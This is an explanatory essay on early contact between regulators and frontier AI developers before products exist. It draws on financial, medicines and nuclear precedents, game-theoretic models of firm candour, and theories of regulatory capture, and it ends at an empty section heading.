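# Early Contact Between Regulators and AI Developers Before Products Exist

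## What early engagement with a regulator is

Early engagement is contact between a firm and a public body about a product the firm is still planning or developing, before it applies for approval or releases anything. Financial regulators and medicines agencies often do this, and governments have more recently begun something similar with the companies that build the most capable AI models. Supporters think it catches faults while they are still easy to fix, while critics think officials who spend months talking to a firm come to share its views.

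In June 2019 a Geneva-based association that Facebook had helped to create published plans for Libra, a digital coin whose value would rest on a reserve of dollars, euros, pounds, yen and Singapore dollars. Before any coin existed, the association asked the Swiss Financial Market Supervisory Authority (FINMA) how Swiss law would treat it. FINMA (2019) replied publicly that September. On the plans as they stood, Libra would need a payment system licence and strict controls against money laundering. Because issuing a coin goes beyond ordinary payment services, it would also face extra requirements on capital, liquidity and the management of the reserve. The association, not the coin holders, would have to bear the reserve's gains and losses. FINMA called this classification indicative and warned that it might change as the project did. A licensing procedure would start only when the association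 applied for a licence. The Swiss State Secretariat for International Finance (SIF) pointed out that nobody could run such a project in Switzerland without one.

By April 2020, the Libra Association (2020) had published a second white paper with four design changes that it attributed to regulators' concerns. It added coins tied to single currencies, because officials feared that a widely used coin backed by several currencies would interfere with monetary policy. It also built a fuller compliance system, dropped its plan to let anyone help run the network, and added a capital buffer to the reserve. MIT Technology Review's *Facebook’s digital currency project just got a lot less audacious* (2020) described the currency plan as wholly new, but relied on the association's own paper for the reason behind it.

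The project, by then called Diem, moved to the United States in 2021 to concentrate on a dollar stablecoin, according to Central Banking's *Diem confirms sale of stablecoin technology*. On 31 January 2022 it announced the sale of its assets and said it expected to start winding down in the following weeks. In the Diem Association's *Statement by Diem CEO Stuart Levey* (2022), Levey said that regulators' feedback had improved the design, and that a senior American regulator had called it the best project of its kind the government had seen. He also said that talks with federal regulators had made it clear the project could not go ahead.

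It is unclear whether the contact made the product safer or the regulator more lenient. The design changed in ways that plausibly lowered some risks, although the testimony to that comes mostly from the firm. The praise did not lead to a launch, which counts a little against the idea that friendly talks make officials more lenient. But the public never got to use the coin, so no one can observe what harm the changes would have prevented. Most evidence on early engagement has similar gaps, partly because the term covers several rather different arrangements.

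### Five forms of contact

An innovation hub is a regulator's contact point that gives firms informal, non-binding guidance on how the rules apply to a new idea. In October 2023 the European Economic Area had 41 hubs, with at least one in each of its 30 countries, according to the European Supervisory Authorities' *Update on the functioning of innovation facilitators* (2023). Most receive up to 50 enquiries a year, and one of the most common questions is whether an activity needs a licence. The authorities report that some companies hoped for a "stamp of approval" with commercial value, and that others announced on their websites that regulators supported them.

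In a regulatory sandbox, the firm goes on to test a new product on a limited scale under a regulator's supervision, sometimes with relaxed rules. The European Supervisory Authorities explain that a sandbox may use any discretion the law already gives the supervisor, but it cannot waive requirements imposed by EU law. The supervisor agrees a testing plan with the firm and can end the test if the firm departs from it. The term "sandbox" is therefore misleading, at least in Europe, because it suggests a place where the law does not apply. One country gave up its sandbox because firms expected too much from the term, and kept only its hub.

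A no-action letter addresses a narrower worry, that the regulator will take the firm to court. In the letter, the regulator states that it does not intend to take enforcement action over a described product or practice. The SEC's guide *No Action Letters* describes the usual process at the US securities regulator. The firm describes its facts, and if the staff agree, they say they would not recommend enforcement on those facts, though they reserve the right to change their minds. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau offered firmer terms in January 2025. America's Credit Unions' *CFPB withdraws interpretive rules, advisory opinions, policy statements, more* describes a promise by the bureau itself to bring no supervisory or enforcement action over a product in an approved letter. The bureau withdrew the offer after about four months, and Venable's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents*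 (2025) lists both that policy and the bureau's sandbox policy among the withdrawn documents.

Supervision is continuing oversight of a firm, more than of any one product, by officials who can demand inside information and use judgement about when to step in. *Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions* (Eisenbach, Haughwout and colleagues, 2017) describes how the Federal Reserve Bank of New York supervises the biggest banks. Its staff look for unsafe or unsound practices and make sure the banks correct them. The abstract distinguishes this work from regulation, which means writing the rules. A supervisor in regular contact with a bank may well hear about a new product while it is still a plan, and in that sense supervision includes early engagement. Outsiders see little of supervision because many of its activities and actions are confidential, as the New York Fed's research blog,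 Liberty Street Economics, acknowledges.

Pre-submission advice is guidance that an approving agency gives a developer before the developer applies for approval. According to *Scientific advice and protocol assistance*, a company presents its plan for testing a medicine to the European Medicines Agency (EMA) and asks specific questions about it. The company may ask whether its plan for deriving a product's specifications is acceptable, but not whether the specifications themselves are. The agency also won't judge whether trial results are good enough before the company applies. The advice binds neither side. Under EMA's *European Medicines Agency Guidance for Applicants seeking scientific advice and protocol assistance*, a company should ask about a study already under way only if it can still change the design.

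The US Food and Drug Administration runs a comparable programme for medical devices. FDA's *Requests for Feedback and Meetings for Medical Device Submissions* (2025) states that the programme is voluntary and that a meeting that goes well does not guarantee a favourable decision. The agency also offers "informational meetings", in which a company describes what it is developing. Officials may ask clarifying questions, but the company should not expect feedback.

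| Form | Timing | Does the advice bind? | Powers behind it | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Innovation hub | From the first idea onwards | No | The hub only answers questions, but its host authority often licenses or supervises | Often an annual overview or a list of common questions; about a fifth of European hubs keep their reports internal |
| Regulatory sandbox | Once there is something to test, before a full launch | The firm must keep to the testing plan | The authority can end the test, and the firm still needs any licence the law requires | Varies by country; the UK regulator names the firms it accepts |
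| No-action letter | Whenever the firm is unsure of its legal position | It restrains the regulator for now; the securities regulator's staff can change their view | Enforcement, which the letter holds back | At the securities regulator, a public compilation of letters |
| Supervision | Continuous | Informal advice may not, but supervisors can insist on corrections | Demands for information, orders and penalties | Little |
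| Pre-submission advice | While the developer can still change its studies | No | The same agency later grants or refuses approval | For European medicines, a summary after approval; for US devices, the agency keeps even the request confidential |

Advice in these arrangements is seldom binding, but firms take it seriously, probably because the adviser or a colleague at the same agency will later decide whether to grant a licence or approval, or whether to sue. Libra would have had little reason to care about FINMA's indicative classification if FINMA had no power to refuse it a licence.

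### The life of a frontier model

A frontier lab is a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models. Its product goes through roughly five overlapping stages, and what anyone can know about the product differs a good deal from stage to stage.

The lab first makes a plan, roughly deciding how much computing power to use, what data to train on, when to start and which safeguards to build. It can often forecast how well the model will predict text, since that tends to follow regular curves as training grows. It is much worse at forecasting particular abilities, such as whether the model could help someone break into a computer network, so any danger described in the plan is an estimate.

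During the training run, the lab can replace some of the estimates with measurements by saving and testing intermediate versions of the model. Later rounds of training, which shape how the model answers and what it refuses, can change the results. Staff often start using the model soon after the training run, and sometimes before training has finished. They give it real work, including writing code and running experiments, and learn how it behaves when it has tools and permissions. Before any customer has seen the model, a thief could already steal it, or it could do damage inside the company's own systems.

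Next, the lab and perhaps outsiders test the finished model. Pre-deployment testing means examination of a trained model by an outside body before its public release. It can show that a model has a dangerous ability or that a safeguard fails. It is harder to show that an ability is absent, because a better prompt or better tools may bring it out later. Only after release can anyone see how large numbers of people use and misuse the model. A lab can still change or withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers, but if it has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), it cannot recall the copies.

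People confuse three kinds of dealings with government that happen at different stages of development. A lab can share a development plan, which sets out its intentions and forecasts; give access to a finished model, which an outsider can measure; or seek permission to release, which requires an official with the power to refuse. A lab could do any one of these without the others. Medicines and devices agencies similarly separate advice on a plan from judgement of the results. The American "informational meeting" is probably the closest existing parallel to a lab briefing officials on what it intends to train.

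At the time of early contact, less is known about a model, but more of it can still be changed. Officials who wait for the finished model get better evidence, but by then the developer has spent the money and may have been using the model for some time. At every stage, the developer has most of the information. For this reason, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt et al., 2024) argues that developers should report safety-critical information to government and others, so that policymakers can write better-targeted rules.

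### AI safety institutes

At this stage, developers usually deal with an AI safety institute, a government body that tests and studies advanced AI, generally without power to make or enforce rules. Examples are the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Governments set up these institutes largely to find out what was happening in AI. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes how, after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the British government created an institute to monitor risks but, unlike the EU, refrained from regulating the development of frontier models. A new government promised in 2024 to close that gap but had not done so by July 2025. The paper proposes a separate, flexible regulator for the most advanced development, which implies that the institute is not one. The American position has been shifting during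 2026, so the lack of regulatory power applies to most institutes but not to every government arrangement.

This makes the comparison with banks and medicines imperfect. A drug company that ignores the European agency's advice has to face the same agency when it applies for approval, whereas a lab that ignores an institute's advice usually doesn't have to face any regulator afterwards. The institute may even depend on the labs, since without legal powers it sees only what they agree to show it.

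Some writers would have frontier labs supervised the way banks are. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* defines supervision by the information-gathering powers and significant discretion that governments grant to supervisors. An institute typically lacks compulsory powers to gather information. Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, suggests that supervision might manage the risks best while leaving room for innovation. The LessWrong post *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* cites his proposal that supervisors should be able to prohibit, delay, modify or undo a model's deployment. The post argues that without some threat of punishment, supervisors would be "mere well-informed spectators".

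The older industries still offer lessons. If contact improves products even where the regulator never uses its powers, some of the benefit may come from the conversation itself, and that part could carry over to an institute. Much less carries over if firms change their designs only because the regulator could refuse approval.

### Softer regulators and safer products

Early contact raises the worry of regulatory capture, in which a regulator persistently favours the regulated firms' interests over the public's because of the firms' influence. Material capture works through rewards, such as the prospect of a well-paid job in the industry. In cultural capture, officials come to share the firms' outlook through status and familiarity, even without rewards. Informational capture happens when officials depend so heavily on a firm for facts and analysis that they reason from its premises without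 noticing.

A single lenient decision doesn't prove any of these, because the firm may have been right. An institute with no rules to relax can still be captured, and the capture would show in what it chose to test, what it published, and what it told ministers.

The effect of early engagement on safety is harder to determine, because studies define success differently. They measure money raised, approval won, design changed, or harm avoided, and only the last two bear on safety.

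Funding is the easiest effect of early engagement to measure. *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding* (2020), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, found that firms raised about 15% more capital after entering the UK's sandbox. The regulator's interest may have reassured investors, but the increase doesn't show whether customers were better off.

Approval rates seem a more relevant measure because medicines agencies approve products partly on safety, but a more lenient regulator would raise them just as safer products would. CenterWatch's *EMA scientific advice leads to higher success rates, shorter assessment times* reports an analysis, by the European agency's own staff and advisers, of applications with outcomes between 2008 and 2012. Companies that changed their clinical plans as the agency recommended were more likely to win authorisation. Their evidence may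 have been better, companies willing to change may already have been better run, or assessors may have been more lenient because they found it awkward to reject a study their colleagues had helped to design.

A design change is better evidence, provided that someone can identify the risk it reduces. In the same analysis, most of the plans that companies submitted were unsuitable for a later judgement of benefits and risks, so the advisers had something to correct. Libra's redesign is also evidence of this kind. Showing that a change prevented harm also requires a comparison with similar products whose makers had no early contact, and regulators rarely collect the data for it. The European Supervisory Authorities found that only 20% of the European hubs use any indicators of their own performance, and gave examples such as the number of firms advised, the number of events held and the wait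 for a meeting.

The strongest evidence is even harder to get for frontier models. A few companies release a few models each year, and the harms people fear most have not yet happened, so there is very little to compare. The best evidence anyone is likely to get is a documented change to a training plan, a safeguard or a release date, together with a good reason to think the lab would not have made the change without the early contact.

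## The case that early contact makes products safer

People who want officials to talk to developers early usually begin by arguing that designs get harder to change as development proceeds. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), for example, assesses a proposed type of reactor in increasingly detailed steps before anyone builds one. It reasons that a designer can change a proposal more easily than a plant that is already under construction or whose expensive parts have already been made.

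ONR later reviewed the significant changes to one such design, the UK version of the European Pressurised Water Reactor. The designers, EDF and AREVA, had proposed or discussed all of them during the assessment, between 2008 and 2012, so early review seems to make changes happen sooner. It is harder to say how much safer the changes made the reactor. ONR thought them proportionate on balance, but it was partly judging its own demands. When ONR explains the process to the public, it also stresses that finding problems early saves the developer money and time. According to ONR's *Improving design assessment for new nuclear power stations*, the nuclear regulators are now adapting their approach, partly because the government wants new plants sooner.

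The argument partly applies to frontier models. Before training, a lab can decide to leave out papers on dangerous biology, a choice that *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* lists among the things developers could report. After training, removing what the model has learned is difficult, and retraining from scratch is very expensive. Security against theft also has to be in place before there is a model to steal. But a lab can still add filters, restrict its customers or postpone the launch once the model is finished, so officials who want only those changes lose less by waiting.

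In 1980, David Collingridge, a professor at the University of Aston, wrote, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," a line that Equitable Growth's *In-use and emerging technologies* quotes. By the time the need is obvious, change has become slow and expensive, partly for political reasons. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes how groups with an interest in keeping a technology grow up around it and obstruct control. Supporters of early contact are in effect betting that officials can learn enough to recognize the need for change while it is still easy.

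### What the developer knows

A developer knows how much computing power it has booked, what data it has collected and what its own tests have found, but officials mostly don't. In *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, Mulani and Whittlestone called the government's resulting inability to see new capabilities coming a "foresight gap". The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, published their proposal in 2023, in the same week that three leading labs promised the British government early access to their models.

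Mulani and Whittlestone doubted that access to models alone would give enough warning. They proposed a voluntary pilot in which labs would send the government a "training run report", ideally at least a month before training began, and update it during training and again before release. The reports would cover computing power and the results of capability tests. Officials couldn't learn some of this by using a finished model, and the government lacked the expertise to run some of the labs' tests itself. Mulani and Whittlestone wanted access as well as reports because using a model might reveal things that its report left out. The whole programme would have needed one policy manager and two specialists.

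Britain adopted the access part of the idea on a much larger scale, through what is now its AI Security Institute. No public scheme for reports before training appears to have followed.

In 2024, *Responsible Reporting*, whose writers included Google DeepMind staff, proposed a wider set of recipients. Developers would tell only governments about current and upcoming training runs. They would also share findings about risks and safeguards with outside experts and with other developers that contributed their own. One company could then learn from another's near miss, and a careless company would know that outsiders could check its claims. Both effects might make products safer even if no official asked for a change.

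The paper acknowledges that if the scheme requires companies to hand over the results of safety tests, some may run fewer tests and others may report inaccurately, by accident or on purpose. For a voluntary scheme, the paper suggests that developers pay a deposit and get it back in stages while they take part in good faith. A law could go further by protecting developers from liability for what they disclose and penalising negligent or deliberate misreporting.

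The paper was written with President Biden's 2023 executive order in mind. That order required developers to tell the federal government about training runs above a very high threshold of computing power. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

### Learning by repeated contact

Governments need skilled people to make sense of such reports, and supporters expect officials to gain some of that skill by dealing with the same companies repeatedly. Wills bases his theory of supervision on this expectation, using banking as his model. Supervisors could interview staff at every level and observe internal meetings, then choose a response, often starting with informal advice. They would need information to avoid guessing, and discretion to act on it without waiting for a new rule.

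Wills's plan would legally bar companies from training a model above some threshold of computing power unless they submitted to supervision. At first the supervisors might do little more than pass good safety practices from one developer to another. If they later found a serious risk, they could intervene in a release or, in extreme cases, revoke the developer's licence. Wills wants officials to see plans, examine models and have a say over release, a power that Mulani and Whittlestone's pilot would not have given them.

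In his full article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills recommends supervision only when no other form of regulation can achieve the goal, the goal matters enough to justify the risks of giving officials discretion, and supervision is capable of achieving it. The last condition is probably the hardest to establish for frontier AI. He concedes that supervisors may act arbitrarily or defer to the industry, that companies may not know how to comply, and that hackers may target the secrets supervisors hold.

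Bennett, in *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, adds that officials learn most when they stay with one company, as the Federal Reserve's teams do at the largest banks. They get to know its technical systems, habits and key people, and may hear informally about a problem before it appears in any report. He thinks this matters especially for AI because some of the worst risks could arise while a lab is using an unreleased model for its own research, and officials who arrive only at release would miss them.

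Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) reach a similar position in *From Principles to Rules*, which considers how detailed the rules should be. They want the law to begin with broad principles, such as a duty to keep risks at an acceptable level. Regulators would watch closely how each developer complied, build expertise, and write more specific rules as good practice became clear. Schuett and colleagues argue that nobody yet knows which safety measures work best, and that the labs are best placed to invent them. They consider a "collaborative relationship" vital because much of the expertise is in the companies.

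They do not assume that the companies mean well, and they argue that market incentives push developers to spend too little on safety. They say some regulators might usefully have permanent desks in the developers' offices, but they also warn about regulatory capture. They accept that detailed rules might be better where good safety measures already exist, or where people outside the labs could invent them equally well.

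One forecast in July 2024 was that governments would clearly regulate frontier AI, and that the remaining question was how. The European Union had just passed its AI Act, which requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them and report serious incidents. The American part of the forecast looked much weaker six months later, when Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI.

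### Time to prepare

Early warning can reduce harm even if the developer changes nothing. Mulani and Whittlestone described policymaking after the launch of ChatGPT as "hasty and panicked", and wanted officials to pass what they learned to standards bodies, regulators and national security advisers before the next surprise. If a lab expected its next model to be unusually good at finding software flaws, a government with a few months' notice could press hospitals and power companies to repair their systems before the model's release. Wills proposes letting supervisors influence the order in which people get access to a model, so that institutions that safety depends on have time to adapt.

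In such a case the model is as dangerous as before, but the world is better prepared for it. That improves safety, and it depends less on officials knowing how to build a model than the cost-of-change argument does. But officials must be free to pass the warning on. An official who has promised to keep a training plan secret can't easily tell a hospital why it should hurry. Mulani and Whittlestone proposed that labs and officials agree beforehand on how each side may use and share a given piece of information.

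### Why a firm would be candid

All these arguments depend on developers telling officials the truth, even when it might delay a product. Game theory gives some reason to think they would. Scholz (1984), in *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement*, treated enforcement as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game where either side can gain in a single round by exploiting the other, but both do better if both cooperate. He illustrated it with yearly figures loosely based on two California pollution cases, using hypothetical outcomes where real ones were missing.

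| | Agency is flexible | Agency enforces strictly |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm complies** | Firm pays $2 million; pollution falls by 100 tons | Firm pays $4 million; pollution falls by 125 tons |
| **Firm evades** | Firm pays $1 million; pollution falls by 50 tons | Firm pays $3 million; pollution falls by 75 tons |

If the firm and the agency deal with each other only once, evasion costs the firm less whatever the agency does, and strict enforcement removes more pollution whatever the firm does. So the firm evades and the agency is strict, although both would prefer that the firm comply and the agency be lenient.

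The agency and the firm can avoid this outcome if they deal with each other repeatedly. The agency can play "tit for tat", starting by cooperating and then copying whatever the firm did in the previous round. Whether the firm then cooperates depends on its discount factor, the value it puts today on one unit of benefit in the next round. The factor is low if the firm is impatient or doubts that there will be a next round. With the figures in the table, a factor above 0.5 makes compliance the better choice. Scholz estimated that an ordinary industrial corporation had a factor of about 0.8.

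Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, adopted this game but doubted that firms care only about money. Braithwaite's interviews with executives in industries from coal mining to medicines had persuaded him that many also want to obey the law and do what is right. An agency that relies on punishment destroys that goodwill, but less scrupulous firms will exploit one that relies on persuasion. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore recommended a pyramid of measures that starts with persuasion and rises through increasingly severe sanctions. They expected that the tougher the sanctions at the top, the less often the agency would need them. *Consequences of tit-for-tat enforcement* (2019) adds the hypothesis that the strategy is likely to work only if regulators have the institutional capacity to keep the law in line with the moral views of those they regulate.

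Tit for tat requires the agency to know what the developer did in the last round, and with a development plan it may not know. In a simplified version of the game, with illustrative numbers, a developer receives 3 in each period if it is candid and the agency helps it. It receives 4 if it hides something and the agency, unaware, still helps. Once the agency catches an evasion, it punishes the developer in every later period, and the developer receives 1 in each. The chance that the agency catches an evasion in any one period is *q*, and the developer's discount factor is *d*.

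By hiding something for one period, the developer gains 1. With chance *q*, it then loses 2 in every later period, and that stream of losses is worth 2*d*/(1 − *d*) today. Candour pays when the expected loss is at least as large as the gain:

*q* × 2*d*/(1 − *d*) ≥ 1, or, rearranged, *d* ≥ 1/(1 + 2*q*).

If officials catch every evasion, *q* is 1 and a developer needs a discount factor of only 0.33 to have a selfish reason to be candid. If they catch one in ten, it needs 0.83. Scholz's ordinary corporation, at 0.8, would be candid in the first case and evasive in the second, even though the help and the threatened punishment are the same. If officials never catch an evasion, no developer that discounts the future at all has a selfish reason to be candid. Scholz drew the same conclusion about an agency that can never find out what a firm has done.

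The numbers make early contact look more effective than it may be, because they assume that punishment is severe and permanent. An AI safety institute may be able to do little more than withdraw its help and complain to ministers. If that leaves an evasive developer with a payoff of 2 instead of 1, the required discount factor rises to 0.91 when one evasion in ten is detected. Scholz pointed out that a permanent blacklist gives a firm no reason to reform, and an institute could hardly refuse for good to deal with one of the few companies it exists to study. Competition further weakens the incentive to cooperate, because a lab that expects the next model to decide the whole market has little reason to care about its relations with officials afterwards.

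Cooperation therefore depends on detection, which is easier for some parts of a plan than for others. A large training run needs chips, electricity and a building, and people outside the lab usually know about all three. Only a handful of employees may know about a worrying result from an internal test. Bennett concedes that even supervisors with wide powers rely on companies to select and organise the information they see. In *Really responsive regulation*, Baldwin and Black (2008) asked what enforcement theories such as tit for tat could offer regulators who struggle with detection.

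Ayres and Braithwaite identified another way for the game to break down. If an agency comes to value the firm's profits as well as its own goals, it may eventually prefer being exploited to fighting. It then stops punishing the firm, which no longer has a reason to cooperate.

### What officials can read in a plan

Even if the developer is entirely candid, officials still have to understand what it tells them. Schuett and colleagues assume that it is much easier to judge whether a company's safety practices are adequate than to specify those practices in advance, and that regulators already have, or soon will have, some of the necessary expertise. That is plausible for a finished safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough, because a competent reader can look for gaps in it. A plan for a model that does not yet exist offers much less evidence to examine.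 Officials would need a mix of technical skill, security and independence, which *Responsible Reporting* calls a new "muscle" and expects governments to take a long time to develop. Until then, officials will often need the developer to explain what its plan means.

A developer's plan may also be a poor guide to what the finished model can do. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) lists the unexpected appearance of dangerous capabilities among the main reasons frontier AI is hard to regulate. Mulani and Whittlestone hoped that figures on computing power would help officials forecast what was coming. These figures probably help officials decide how quickly to prepare, but they do little to help them predict a particular ability.

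If labs reported repeatedly, as Mulani and Whittlestone proposed, measurements would gradually replace forecasts. This would help a good deal, but Collingridge's dilemma would still apply, since the evidence improves as the technology becomes harder to change. The dilemma is milder for AI models than for reactors, because a lab can withhold a finished model or release it to only a few customers without demolishing anything. It is most severe for dangers that arise inside the lab before release.

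Poor forecasts also weaken the threat of punishment that is supposed to keep developers honest. When a model turns out to be more dangerous than its plan suggested, officials may be unable to tell whether the lab hid something or guessed wrong, so they may suspect an honest lab or excuse an evasive one. Officials can fairly hold a developer to what it knew when it wrote the plan, such as the computing power it had booked and the tests it had run, but they can hardly punish it for a forecast that anyone might have got wrong.

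## The case that early contact breeds capture

Officials who need a developer to explain its plan may come to see the plan as the developer does. Critics think this danger is greatest at the beginning, when there are usually no rules, no public record and no outsiders taking part. An American agency writing a rule, by contrast, normally has to publish a draft and let anyone comment. In 2003 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, proposed to free them from more state laws. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, reports that the agency received more than 2,700 letters, and that the vast majority of those that were not form letters opposed the proposal. The agency kept the core of it anyway, but the letters left a record that Congress's auditors could later examine.

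When a lab talks confidentially with regulators about a model it has not yet trained, outsiders have nothing to examine, and the lab gets to frame the problem. For example, it might tell officials that the main risk of its next model is that criminals will use it to break into computers, and show them a good test for that. Officials may sensibly build their own work around the test and never ask what the model might do inside the lab before release. This can happen without anyone lying to them, and they may never find out what they missed.

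Officials with access to a finished model are less exposed to this, because they can choose their own tests and run them. If they also decide whether the lab may release the model, the lab has much more to gain by influencing them.

### What industries want from regulators

In 1971 the Chicago economist George Stigler argued, in *The theory of economic regulation*, that industries as a rule acquire regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit. He never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, although most people now associate it with him. Stigler thought companies with enough political power would use it to keep out competitors, and that they often prefer this to a cash subsidy, which they would have to share with every newcomer. His examples included the Civil Aeronautics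 Board, which had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938.

He thought voters put up with such policies because learning about them takes too much effort. Quotas on imported oil cost Americans at least $5 billion a year, but each voter lost too little to make studying the subject worthwhile. The oil companies had a lot at stake and could offer politicians money and votes.

Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Trucks took business from railways mainly on short journeys, so he expected stricter limits where the average rail journey was short, and he found them. Limits were also higher in states with better roads, but a legislature with no interest in helping railways might have made the same choice. His second test, on occupational licensing, produced weaker results. He admitted they were "not robust", and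 more than half of his estimates were statistically insignificant.

The theory fits early contact with frontier labs in that a few companies have billions of dollars at stake, while hardly any member of the public has reason to follow technical talks about an unreleased model. It fits less well in that an AI safety institute usually has no licences to withhold from the labs' competitors. A lab is more likely to want the institute to leave a risk alone, or to tell ministers that a new law is unnecessary. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, call the weakening of regulation under industry influence "corrosive capture", and think that most of the recent complaints about capture are about this kind.

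Stigler saw little point in preaching to regulators who favoured the railways. He thought reformers should change the commission's political support and stop rewarding its members for their services to the industry.

### The price of an honest report

Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, modeled the question of rewards formally, with a firm, an agency and Congress. The firm knows whether it can produce cheaply. Congress doesn't know, and would leave the firm less profit if it did. The agency sometimes finds hard evidence of the firm's costs, which it can report or pretend not to have found. Since the firm loses money if the agency reports, it has a reason to pay the agency to stay silent.

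Companies usually reward regulators with something other than a bribe. Laffont and Tirole list future jobs, personal friendships, help for politicians who have influence over the agency, and silence about the agency's failings. A lab can also reward an AI safety institute that has no legal powers by giving it access to the next model.

Favours lose value on the way to the official. In the model, giving the agency something worth $1 costs the firm $(1 + λ), where λ covers costs such as the risk of prosecution and the awkwardness of paying in kind. A firm that would lose *D* if the agency reported will spend at most *D* to prevent it, so the official can receive at most *D*/(1 + λ). If *k* stands for 1/(1 + λ), the share of the firm's stake that favours can deliver, a self-interested official reports only when the reward *R* for reporting is large enough:

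*R* > *kD*

Suppose an official finds a flaw in a planned model, and reporting it would cause a delay that costs the lab $50 million. Even if only 1% of that sum can reach the official as favours, the reward for reporting must exceed $500,000 to outweigh them. No civil servant gets a bonus that large for a report, although pride, conscience and the hope of promotion also count towards the reward. Strict limits on later jobs in the industry would help by lowering *k*, the share that can reach the official.

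Changing the illustrative numbers gives some support to both sides of the debate. If the lab could fix the same flaw during planning for $2 million, the reward would need to exceed only $20,000, so an early report is easier to secure. But months of friendly contact may make favours easier to deliver. If *k* rises to 3% and the flaw still costs $50 million to fix, the reward would need to exceed $1.5 million. The reward may also be smaller early on, because an official who warns about a model that doesn't yet exist has little evidence to show and may get no credit for being right.

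The stake *D* also depends on what officials can do with the information. A lab that shares a plan with an institute may lose little if an official can only write a critical memo, but it may lose the whole launch if the official can refuse permission to release. The power that makes a lab take officials seriously therefore also gives it more reason to win them over. Laffont and Tirole concluded that the best response to the threat of capture is to design regulation so that interest groups have less at stake in it.

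### Identity, status and relationships

The official in Laffont and Tirole's model knows that keeping quiet can be rewarded, but Kwak, a law professor, thinks most regulators probably don't see themselves as trading favours for personal gain. In his account of cultural capture, they come to favour an industry through group identity, status and personal relationships, often without noticing.

Identity matters because people more readily trust members of their own group. In an experiment Kwak cites, trainee officers in the Swiss military trusted members of their own platoon more than members of other platoons, even though they had been assigned to platoons at random. He also describes a 2010 visit to a large financial institution by staff setting up a new consumer protection agency. An executive introduced himself to someone he thought was one of the visitors. The person replied, "No, I'm one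 of you," and then named the bank regulator they worked for.

People also defer to those with high status, even when the status has nothing to do with the matter at hand. Experimenters gave some players a star, supposedly for doing well in a trivia quiz but in fact more or less at random. Other players then offered those with stars more money in a bargaining game. Before the financial crisis, bankers were rich and glamorous, and several Nobel laureates in economics supported the theories behind new financial products. A regulator who couldn't follow the mathematics had some reason to defer to them. An official with little experience of training large models may defer to a lab's leading scientists for the same reason.

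Personal relationships make it unpleasant to disappoint someone. In another study, supermarket cashiers responded to the productivity of colleagues directly behind them, who could watch them work, but not if the two rarely shared a shift. The blogger Steve Randy Waldman noticed a similar effect on himself after meeting US Treasury officials in 2009. He came away flattered and more sympathetic, and wrote that he had been "corrupted, a little". A lab's staff could charm an official just as easily as those officials charmed a critic.

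These experiments mostly involved small sums and no serious responsibility, so they don't show that an official would overlook a dangerous flaw to please a friend. Kwak accepts that it will usually be impossible to prove that cultural capture decided a policy, and he conceded the point to his critics again in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016). He also mentions the US Environmental Protection Agency, where identity probably works the other way because people who join tend to have strong views about protecting the environment. Some people presumably join an AI safety institute because advanced AI worries them, and they may be hard to win over, even if they trained alongside the labs' staff and still see them socially.

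Kwak expects cultural capture to matter most when an issue is complicated and the agency has little capacity to study it, because regulators then rely on the people they trust. These conditions apply more to a development plan for a frontier model than to a finished model.

Large firms also have more chances to build trust. In early 2011 Gary Gensler, who then chaired the American derivatives regulator, said that there had been 475 meetings in the previous five months, and that more than 90% were probably with larger institutions or corporations. Early talks about frontier models are likely to be even more lopsided, because only a few companies can afford to train one. Officials may learn from those companies what counts as a reasonable safeguard, and later apply that standard to a smaller developer that takes a different approach.

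### Advisers who judge their own advice

Early contact can also make it harder for officials to reverse their own advice, a problem that most theories of capture don't address. An official who told a lab in March that its planned safeguards looked sound may find it awkward to say in October that they fail. She would have to admit a mistake, and the lab could fairly complain that it had spent money following her advice. Stating in the guidance that the advice isn't binding does not remove the embarrassment. Critics of the US Food and Drug Administration have raised a similar worry about its close work with Biogen on an Alzheimer's drug.

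The argument is plausible, but few studies seem to have tested it directly. The approval figures for European medicines could reflect either better studies or assessors' embarrassment about rejecting plans they had advised on. Advising on a plan could even make an official stricter, since she knows its weak points and what the developer promised to do about them.

A formal model supports one obvious remedy, having different people advise and judge, but its argument concerns bribery. *The Public Management of Risk* (Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet, 2010) compares a single body that monitors a firm before and after an accident with two separate bodies, one for each stage. It assumes that large bribes are disproportionately hard to pass unnoticed. If, for illustration, the cost of passing a bribe is the square of its size, one bribe of 10 costs 100, while two bribes of 5 cost 50 in total. A firm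 that deals with one monitor throughout can spread its bribes over more occasions and so buy silence more cheaply. With two monitors, the second may expose both the firm's carelessness and the first monitor's corruption.

Canada's Department of Transport once set aviation safety standards, licensed airlines, ran airports and investigated accidents. As concern about its independence grew, the government created a separate board to investigate accidents. The US Department of Energy instead merged its safety guidance and safety oversight offices, and Hiriart and colleagues doubted that this was wise.

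If an AI institute separates the adviser from the assessor, the assessor would have to learn the lab's systems and people from scratch. Bennett wants officials to stay with one lab because they build up this knowledge. The institute could reduce the repeated work by letting the adviser brief the assessor in writing, while the assessor alone decides what to test and what to conclude. Even that may be difficult with a small staff.

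### How companies influence AI policy

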